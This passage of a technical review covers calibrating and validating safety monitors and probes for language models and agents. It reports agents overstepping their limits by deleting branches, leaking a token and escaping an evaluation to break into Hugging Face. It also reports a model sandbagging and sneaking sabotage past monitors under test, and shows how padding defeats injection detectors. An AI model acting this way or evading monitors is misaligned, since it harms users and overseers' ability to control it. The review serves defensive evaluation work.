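To limit false alarms, an operator sets the threshold using a calibration set of safe cases not used in training. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 curated prompts to limit the false-positive rate to 5%, so about ten of the prompts scored above the threshold. The actual false-positive rate can still be higher than 5%, because the 200 prompts may happen to include too few high-scoring ones.

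To guard against this, an operator needs a minimum number of safe cases. Let α be the highest false-positive rate the operator accepts and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it, which is 5% for 95% confidence. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest of m safe scores. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all safe cases exceed.
2. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold is below t, which means that all m calibration scores are below t.
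3. Each score is below t with probability 1 − α. If the cases are independent, all m are below t with probability (1 − α)^m.
4. The operator needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Independent safe cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
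| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer cases, no threshold gives the required confidence, not even one set at the highest calibration score. Gao, who uses this rule, has the detector abstain when this happens.

With more safe cases in the calibration set, the operator can lower the threshold so that a few of them score above it. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, one of 100 safe cases can score above the threshold, or 11 of 372. Setting the threshold at the top 5% of scores would allow five and 18. The stricter numbers leave a margin for chance variation in the sample, but the detector then misses more unsafe cases. In percentage terms, the margin shrinks as the calibration set grows.

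The cases have to be independent, so ten runs of one task don't count as ten cases. The minimum of 59 cases also concerns only false alarms. A detector whose scores are pure noise can meet the 5% limit with that many cases, but it would then flag about as small a share of unsafe cases as of safe ones.

### What one alarm interrupts

The limit has to apply to the alarm unit, which is whatever gets one review or interruption when an alarm is raised. For an agent, this is often the whole task. A false-positive rate of 5% per step becomes 40% per task over ten independent steps, as calculated earlier, and 64% over twenty.

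To keep the false alarm rate at 5% per task with ten independent steps, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per step. It is simpler to score each safe task by its highest step score and use these scores to set the threshold. This also accounts for any dependence between steps. The operator then needs 59 safe tasks for a 5% limit, however many steps each task contains.

Prevalence also depends on the unit being counted. If 20 of 1,000 ten-step tasks each contain one unsafe step, the prevalence is 2% per task but only 0.2% per step. Precision per step can therefore be very different from precision per task, even with the same detector and threshold.

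Counting whole runs can hide badly timed alarms. Felicia and colleagues recorded when each detector first raised an alarm in a rogue run. In 89% of the rogue runs it flagged, the judge raised its first alarm at the rogue step or within the next three steps. The pattern rules did so in 23% of the rogue runs they flagged, about the same as an alarm at a random step (24%). On average, the pattern rules raised their first alarm five steps before anything had gone wrong.

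If we count only well-timed alarms, the share of rogue runs caught falls from 86% to about 20% for the pattern rules and from 95% to 85% for the judge. Stopping a run too early still prevents the violation, but the pattern rules also stop 78% of clean runs, so the operator would lose most of the agent's legitimate work.

### Four settings with fixed limits

Gao tested thresholds in the four settings described in the previous section. In each setting, Gao used safe calibration cases to set thresholds for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, following the stricter rule with 95% confidence, and then applied them unchanged to test data. The table shows the false-positive rate and recall on the test data, in that order, for the detector that combines text and activations.

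| What the detector predicts | Safe calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Whether an AgentDojo agent will carry out an attack | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Whether an agent will fail a task in business software | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

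Gao had decided beforehand that a usable detector should catch at least 80% of cases at both limits, and none did. The figures for refusals may be slightly too high, because 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. Without those requests, recall at the 5% limit is 70.6%.

In the AgentDojo setting, results are counted per security case, and the agent attempts each case ten times. A detector reads each attempt just after the agent receives the injected instruction. A case counts as a false alarm if the detector flags any of its safe attempts, and as a catch if it flags any of its unsafe ones. Of the 82 test cases, 75 include a safe attempt and 38 include an unsafe one, so at least 31 include both.

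Gao also tested a probe that averages activations over the whole request. It had the highest AUROC in this setting, 0.922, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. AUROC is calculated from single attempts, whereas the threshold must be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in most cases, so most unsafe attempts can outscore most safe ones and still fall below the threshold. With only 38 cases, the result is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%, which would still be far too low.

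A different probe, which reads only the last token of the request, exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms. It raised them in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%).

### Three reasons a threshold can fail

A missed target can have three different causes, each with its own remedy.

An operator may have too little calibration data to set a usable alarm threshold. In the business-software setting, Gao had 23 independent safe cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, so the detector never raised an alarm. Reporting its false-positive rate as 0% would be misleading, because it would also have missed every unsafe case.

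The detector of high-stakes messages also had too few safe calibration cases, though the shortage was milder. With 69 safe cases, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest safe score, and the false-positive rate on the test data was only 0.7%. The threshold for the 10% limit caught 74.2% of high-stakes messages with a false-positive rate of 2.3%, still below 5%. With more calibration data, an operator could probably have used a similar threshold under the 5% limit, so the 64.2% recall reported for that limit understates how well the detector separates high-stakes messages from safe ones.

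Extra calibration data won't fix poor separation. Gao had enough data in the refusal setting, with 372 safe requests, but recall for the probe alone was only 74.8%, even with the threshold set at a nominal 5% and no margin for luck. Too many refused requests score no higher than the highest-scoring answered ones, so the operator needs a better detector or has to accept more false alarms.

Developers can train a detector to perform well at the false-positive rates they can tolerate. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal detector to rank well at false-positive rates below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse detector for that limit. The method isn't reliable, though, since a version aimed at the 5% limit lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

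Finally, a threshold may not work as well on new data. The last-token probe in AgentDojo had enough safe calibration cases, and its threshold for the 10% limit was the fifth-highest of 100 safe scores. If the 75 safe test cases had come from the same distribution, we would expect about four false alarms. There were 14, and the chance of that many or more would be 0.17%. The safe test cases therefore almost certainly differed from the calibration cases, which isn't surprising because Gao had used separate user tasks for the two sets. More calibration data from the old tasks would make the threshold more precise for those tasks but wouldn't correct it for new ones.

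The AgentDojo results also depend on how the operator treats retries. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and set the thresholds again, the text detector's recall at the 5% limit rose from 5.3% to 35.7%. That version had only 14 unsafe cases, and recall at the 10% limit ranged from 4.8% to 94.4% depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

An operator can try to repair a threshold without labels by adjusting it until the same share of runs raises an alarm as before. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain. It lowered the regression's false-positive rate from 50–72% to an average of 22–31%. But when only 2% of runs were hijacked, the sequence network's recall fell to 12–27%. Matching the old alarm rate assumes that the new data contain about the same share of attacks as the old, which an operator usually can't know.

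### Jailbreak detectors at 1% and 5%

False-alarm limits of 5% or 10% are high for a chatbot that receives millions of harmless prompts a day, so Tehabsim and colleagues also compared jailbreak detectors at 1%. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals and one that measures only perplexity, which is how improbable the prompt's wording is. They set the thresholds using prompts from real users and averaged detection rates over twelve kinds of attack. The table shows the results for Llama-3.

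| Detector | What it uses | Mean AUROC | Detected at 1% limit | Detected at 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Nearby example prompts, compared by activations | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations linked to refusal | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Perplexity | The text alone | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

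MTK has the highest AUROC and detects the most attacks at the 5% limit, but at the 1% limit the linear probe detects more than twice as many as MTK. No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks at the 1% limit on any of the four models tested. The researchers warn against treating the table as a ranking, because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for this model.

The averages also don't show that some attacks get through almost every time. At the 1% limit, none of the four internal detectors caught any of the Llama-3 prompts with the specially built suffix. The perplexity detector caught all of them, because people rarely write such suffixes. An operator could run it alongside another detector if the two together stay within the false-alarm limit. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with one of the four models, at least one kind of attack had an AUROC of 0.85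 or more but was detected less than 20% of the time at the 5% limit.

These results depend on calibrating with realistic prompts. Like MTK, the other detectors raised too many false alarms when their thresholds were set on curated instructions. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts carried over better to another, though not perfectly. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on an equally small sample of real prompts, so the number of calibration prompts didn't explain the excess.

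Calibrating on curated data can also make recall look better than it is, because it sets the alarm threshold too low. With that threshold, the linear probe detected 88.0% of attacks on Llama-3 but raised false alarms on 12.4% of a set of prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real prompts reduced false alarms to 3.0% and detection to 68.3%. An attack counts as detected if the probe flags the prompt, whether or not the model would have complied with it.

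### Guarantees on the false-positive rate

Some methods choose the threshold to give a statistical guarantee on the false-positive rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of these methods. Its monitor scores a model's output as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold, so each output counts as one unit, however long it is.

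The weaker guarantee holds on average. If k of n safe calibration outputs would raise an alarm, the operator may use the threshold as long as:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, up to four may raise an alarm. The smallest usable calibration set has 19 safe outputs, compared with 59 under the rule described earlier. But the promise concerns the average over many operators who each draw their own calibration set. With 99 outputs and four alarms, any one operator has about a 44% chance of a true false-positive rate above 5%.

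The stronger guarantee holds with high probability, so at most a small share of operators, such as 5%, exceed the limit. Gao's rule provides this kind of guarantee, and it allows only one alarm among 99 safe calibration cases. Schirmer and colleagues suggest using the stronger guarantee when exceeding the limit would have serious consequences and there is enough calibration data.

They tested both methods on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful exchanges. Each method's false-positive rate met its guarantee in every test. On the mathematics problems, the monitors raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution on average, earlier than a more complex method that fits a separate statistical model for each step.

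The guarantee doesn't make a weak score more useful. With a limit of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions by the model Mistral-7B when the score came from a model trained to check mathematical steps, but only about 50% when the score was Mistral's own confidence in its words.

An operator can rely on such a guarantee only under certain assumptions:

- The calibration labels are correct. If someone labels attacks as safe, their high scores push the threshold up and the detector misses more attacks.
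- The calibration cases and the later safe cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. New users, tools or tasks can break this assumption, as in Gao's AgentDojo test. Gao's stronger rule also requires the cases to be independent.
- The operator fixed the detector before calibrating it and did not use the calibration set to choose between designs.
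- One calibration case corresponds to one alarm unit. A limit of 5% per output isn't a limit of 5% per task if a task contains several outputs.

The limit also applies only to safe cases as a whole, so the false-positive rate can exceed it in some groups. In Gao's AgentDojo test at the 5% limit, the text detector's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks, where both of its false alarms occurred. Two false alarms are too few to establish a real difference. An operator who wants the limit to hold for every group of users has to calibrate the detector separately for each group, with enough safe cases in each.

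New attacks don't break the guarantee, which covers only safe cases, but they may lower recall. Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can instead guarantee a maximum miss rate by calibrating on labelled unsafe cases. That guarantee fails if new attacks differ from those cases, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

Neither guarantee fixes precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because precision also depends on how common unsafe cases are. If 2% of cases are unsafe and the false-positive rate is at a guaranteed limit of 5%, at most 29% of alarms are correct, even with perfect recall. At a limit of 1%, the maximum is 67%. The linear probe achieved 41.6% recall on jailbreaks at that limit, and with that recall precision would be 46%.

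## Evidence from detectors in live use

A false-positive limit holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases, and an operator can't check this until the detector scores real traffic. Several developers have published results from live systems or from test data designed to imitate live traffic. These results show fairly well how often detectors raise alarms, but they are a poor guide to how much unsafe behaviour detectors miss.

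### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind built probes to detect users who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The team trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All but 41 of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts, because training with long prompts as well took 22 times the resources.

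Real users also paste in whole code repositories and hold long conversations, so the researchers tested the probes on both. The long prompts contained up to a million tokens, and the attacks among them placed a harmful request before, after or in the middle of harmless code. The test conversations were all about cybersecurity, but only some became malicious after a few turns.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Malicious conversations missed |
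|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
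| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

An invented example shows why averaging fails. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. A 20-token request in a 100-token prompt gives an average of 0.2, which raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at almost exactly −1. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, but hundreds of thousands of small weights on harmless tokens can still outweigh those on the request.

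The MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It rarely misses a long attack, but a long prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. A larger version flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The rolling-window probe averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average. In the example, a window inside the harmful request averages 5, while a window with one odd token that scores 5 averages −0.4. The probe handled long prompts well even though its training data contained none.

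No design did well on conversations. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the malicious ones, and the linear probe that missed the fewest malicious conversations flagged three-quarters of the harmless ones. The percentages for harmless conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61, so small differences between them mean little.

To set thresholds and compare detectors, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and the rolling-window probe 2.64%. When the researchers cut the weight on misses to a fifth of its original value, the probe had the lower error, at 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Gemini. This was partly because they could adjust the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, whereas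 the judge gives a fixed yes or no. The choice between a probe and a judge therefore depends partly on how the operator weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

The researchers report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their paper gives no flag rates or review outcomes for those probes. However, some of the harmless test prompts came from real users, and the rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts. At a million such prompts a day, that rate would produce 7,000 false alarms a day. Every detector in the study also missed some attacks designed to evade detection.

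### A cheap detector backed by a costly one

A developer can reduce false alarms by having a detector that uses more compute check the doubtful cases, an arrangement called a cascade. In the Gemini version, the probe has two thresholds, for example 0.2 and 0.9. The system accepts prompts that score below 0.2, flags those above 0.9, and sends the rest to a language-model judge.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts that went to the judge as 8% in one passage and about 3% in another. Sending more prompts to the judge than in the best setting increased the error, presumably because the probe was more often right than the judge on prompts where the probe was confident.

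Anthropic's cascade is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe can't flag an exchange by itself.

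Combining two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

But neither cascade can catch an attack that the probe rates as clearly harmless. If Anthropic's probe sent 95% of attacks to the second stage and the final score caught 90% of those, the system would catch 85.5% of all attacks. A developer who tests only the second stage would overestimate the system's recall.

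### Log-only trials

In a log-only trial, also called a shadow deployment, the detector scores real traffic but its alarms trigger nothing. The operator counts the alarms and can have people review them. Users lose no work to false alarms, and the operator learns how many interruptions or reviews to expect.

Cunningham and colleagues ran such a trial from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had blocked everything it passed on, users would have seen about 110 times as many interruptions.

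The flag rate also puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, even without review. If all 500 flagged queries were harmless, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%, because almost all queries are harmless. Precision remains unknown until someone reviews the alarms. If one query in 100,000 sought help with such weapons, at most ten of the 500 alarms could be correct, so precision would be at most 2%.

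Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% for an earlier system. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and is the increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries, so the two rates are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new design probably explains little of the apparent improvement.

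A log-only trial can't show how people and agents will react once the detector acts. After a refusal, a user may rephrase the request several times and set off more alarms. An agent may look for another route after a block, as the one in Claude Code does. A trial can also overcount alarms, because a run may raise several when a live detector would have stopped it at the first.

### Unsafe cases that nobody reviews

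Recall is the main measure missing from a log-only trial. If reviewers read only the flagged cases, they won't find the unsafe cases that the detector missed.

Suppose a detector scores 100,000 agent runs and flags 200. Reviewers read all 200 and confirm that 60 are unsafe, so precision is 30%. To estimate how many unsafe runs the detector missed, they read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 99,800 and find none.

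This doesn't mean that there are none. The reasoning that gave the minimum size of a calibration set also gives an upper limit on p, the share of unflagged runs that are unsafe. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value at which (1 − p)^3,000, the chance of a clean sample, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

Among 99,800 runs, 0.1% is about 100, which is more than the 60 unsafe runs the detector caught. Its recall could therefore be anywhere from 37.5% (60 / 160) to 100%. At five minutes per run, the review would have taken 250 hours.

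Showing that recall is at least 90% would take far more work, because the reviewers would have to rule out seven or more missed runs. If there were seven, a sample covering a share f of the unflagged runs would miss them all with a probability of about (1 − f)^7. To reduce this to 5%, the sample would have to cover about 35% of the unflagged runs, or roughly 35,000.

A sample of this size is less informative when the behaviour is rarer. In Anthropic's trial, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Even if all those flags were correct, finding no missed cases in a sample of 3,000 unflagged queries would still be consistent with the system missing twice as many cases as it caught, so recall could be as low as 33%.

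The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe case they read. If they overlook half, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%.

An operator can learn more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on cases where misses are likely. In a cascade like Anthropic's, those are the 5.45% of queries that the probe escalated but the system didn't flag. If 3,000 random cases from this group contain nothing unsafe, misses in the group make up at most about 0.0055% of all traffic. Reviewers still have to sample the other 94.5%, because attacks the probe doesn't recognise at all end up there.

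Staged attacks also provide evidence about misses. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past Anthropic's final system and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't show what share of real attacks gets through, since real attackers may use other methods.

### Rates from released products

Anthropic has also tested the classifier that checks tool calls in Claude Code. The site gu-log (2026) reports that the classifier's first stage, which uses little compute, raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full two-stage system on 0.4%. At 0.4% per call, a session of 50 calls has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the calls are independent.

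Anthropic tested how often the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode caught real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Incidents of this kind at the company include an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 such real actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic tasks.

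The miss rate on real actions is more relevant, but the 17% figure is based on only nine misses among 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Someone had also presumably noticed all 52 actions. If the classifier and the people who noticed them tend to overlook the same things, the true miss rate is higher.

Records of user approvals can't replace these labels, because users with approval fatigue may approve unsafe actions. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see.

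Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a much higher alarm rate. Classifiers check every request, and when one fires, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Part of the difference from the 0.05% in the log-only trial comes from counting sessions instead of queries, and the Fable classifiers also cover more topics. A false alarm is also less disruptive here, because the user still gets an answer.

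*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. These are harmless exam questions, so a biologist or chemist may see far more false alarms than the average rate suggests. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that, with thresholds set on general conversations, their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

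### Why a validation expires

A validation applies to one version of a detector, monitoring one model with a particular set of tools and users. If the operator starts accepting million-token prompts, an unchanged probe that averages over tokens may stop catching attacks. New tools can raise the false-positive rate, as the tests with unfamiliar tool names showed. If a chatbot for the general public becomes popular with chemists, both the false-positive rate and the share of unsafe requests may change.

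Developers also change the detectors themselves, so flag rates measured on an old version don't apply to the new one. After users complained about Fable 5's safeguards, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers to deal with new threats.

Another weakness of probes is that the activations they read change whenever a developer retrains the model. Duan (2026) measured the effect in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updating the models in up to twelve ways, and testing the unchanged probes on the updated models. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

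Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by five points or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. The other updates were light fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of added weights. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least five points, and about one in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

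The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all updates, including the mostly harmless quantization.

| What the probe detects | Probes that lost 5 points or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −8.9 points | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −2.4 points | −10.0 points |
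| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −1.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 7.9% | −0.5 points | −3.3 points |

The high-stakes probes' AUROC falls only slightly, but their recall falls much more. The recall figures are rough because each test set contains at most about 150 safe examples.

When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically regained 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but the old probes no longer read it correctly. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, which the old probe can then read.

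This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The developer still needs labelled cases to check whether a repaired probe is good enough to use. The result also comes from only two models, both fairly small.

A probe's stability on one model may not carry over to another. Duan's most stable probes distinguished unsafe requests from safe lookalikes in XSTest. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on XSTest lost about eight to ten points of AUROC when researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests. Probes that instead represent each input by its similarity to reference examples lost less than five points on average in every setting.

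A model update can also weaken detectors that read text instead of activations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

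These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. They do show that we can't infer a detector's recall on Astra from its recall on GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools by outside customers.

A drop in flags after an update is also hard to interpret, because the model may be misbehaving less or the monitor may be missing more. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the old model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, there would be 80 flags. A new model with 40 flags may have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times if the monitor now catches only 40%. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra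 does behave better, but the number of flags alone doesn't establish this.

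## What to require before a detector may trigger an action

Each test described so far can miss a failure that another would catch, so an operator needs to run several, in a sensible order. The operator also has to decide in advance which results would justify which action. Existing proposals cover parts of this process.

### Existing proposals

Abbasi and colleagues give seven recommendations for testing detectors that read agent records:

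1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and average precision, both at stated prevalences such as 1% to 10%.
2. Say which kinds of safe case the test contains, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each kind of attack.
3. Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
4. Fix thresholds without using test data. If new tools are likely, train with dropout.
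5. Include a simple baseline that reads the text, and alter any feature an attacker controls.
6. When testing on a second benchmark, also train and test the same kind of detector within that benchmark.
7. Test released and untrained monitors in the same way, including their built-in decision rule.

Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. At 2% prevalence, the regression on tool counts and summary features had an average precision of 0.232, compared with about 0.022 for random scores.

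The fifth recommendation comes from a padding experiment. In AgentDrift, hijacked runs tend to contain short tool outputs, and the detectors had learned to use this pattern. The researchers added 1,200 characters to each tool output that carried an injected instruction, which an attacker could easily do. Recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the regression, from 68.2% to zero for the sequence network, and from 79.6% to 53.1% for the step-embedding detector. The researchers did not check whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent.

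The recommendations don't cover checking the labels, the number of safe cases needed to set a threshold, or the effects of blocking. Abbasi and colleagues did not test against attackers who adapt to the detector, and only one of the eleven evaluations they audited did.

Gao proposes a contract with eight fields, which the tester fills in before the test. The last column of the table shows how an operator might fill it in for an invented detector, a probe for an office agent that handles 20,000 tasks a week.

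| Field | What the tester fixes | Entry for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour to detect | The agent sends company data to an outsider on an attacker's instruction |
| Observability | The information a competing text detector receives | Everything the agent has read and written so far |
| Identity | What must stay on one side of a split | All runs of the same task |
| Timing | When the detector produces a score | Just before each outgoing e-mail or file transfer |
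| Unit | What one alarm interrupts | One task |
| Comparator | The detector it has to beat | A text classifier trained on the same examples |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Safe tasks from the company's own users, with false alarms on at most 0.5% |
| Cost | The price of running the detector and acting on it | Three minutes of a user's time per false alarm |

Gao distinguishes three levels of claim. The lowest is that a signal is readable, which requires a probe that ranks held-out cases well. The second is that the probe adds predictive value, which also requires it to improve on a competitive text detector given the same information at the same moment. The highest is that the detector supports a valid alarm policy, which requires a rule that turns scores into one alarm per unit, a threshold locked on separate data, a measured false-positive rate, enough unsafe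 test cases, a check that the threshold carries over to new data, and stated costs.

A program assigns the level by fixed rules, so a researcher can't upgrade the claim after seeing the results. None of Gao's four settings reached the highest level. The detectors of high-stakes messages and refusals reached the middle level, and the two agent detectors reached only the lowest. The AgentDojo test had 38 unsafe cases, below its planned minimum of 40.

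The contract doesn't require a minimum precision or an audit of the labels. Gao says the contract does not authorise deployment and treats the benefit of intervening as a separate question. Gao cites earlier work in which letting a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 intervene could make an agent less successful.

OpenAI's proposal concerns the whole system around the detector. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model practises tasks and receives rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised arguments, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.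 Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines, which cover only training, call for live monitoring with high recall, an alert that reaches an on-call person, and an automatic pause before harm occurs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. These rules specify who must act on an alarm, which the two academic proposals do not. But "high recall" still needs a numerical threshold and a limit on false alarms.

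OpenAI has also published some evidence about its monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on that evaluation. It later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its improved monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, nobody has published an independent validation of this replay. The replay also tested the monitors on a known case, because OpenAI improved them after the incident. In September, the monitors flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay, but one success doesn't establish recall.

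Official work on standards is at an early stage in the UK. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI plans to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. The commentator thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

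### The tests in order

The sequence below combines these proposals with evidence from earlier sections. It starts with tests that need little new data, and each step relies on the ones before it.

1. Define the behaviour, the alarm unit, the action and the acceptable error rates. This prevents a tester from reporting a 5% false-positive rate per step when users experience 40% per task.
2. Check a sample of labels from each class against independent evidence, such as tool logs. This catches honest mistakes labelled as lies and ignored attacks labelled as hijacks.
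3. Split the data by question, task or user, with separate parts for training, design choices, calibration and the final test. This catches memorised tasks, as in Zavrak's experiment.
4. Compare the detector with crude baselines and a text classifier, and test it on hard negatives. This catches shortcuts, like those of the probe that would have blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests in Schwarz's matched pairs.
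5. Hold out whole families of data and, for agents, whole sets of tools. This catches detectors like those that were near perfect on AgentDrift and at chance on AgentDojo.
6. Freeze the detector, then set the threshold on safe cases from the operator's own traffic. This catches thresholds that meet their limit only on curated prompts.
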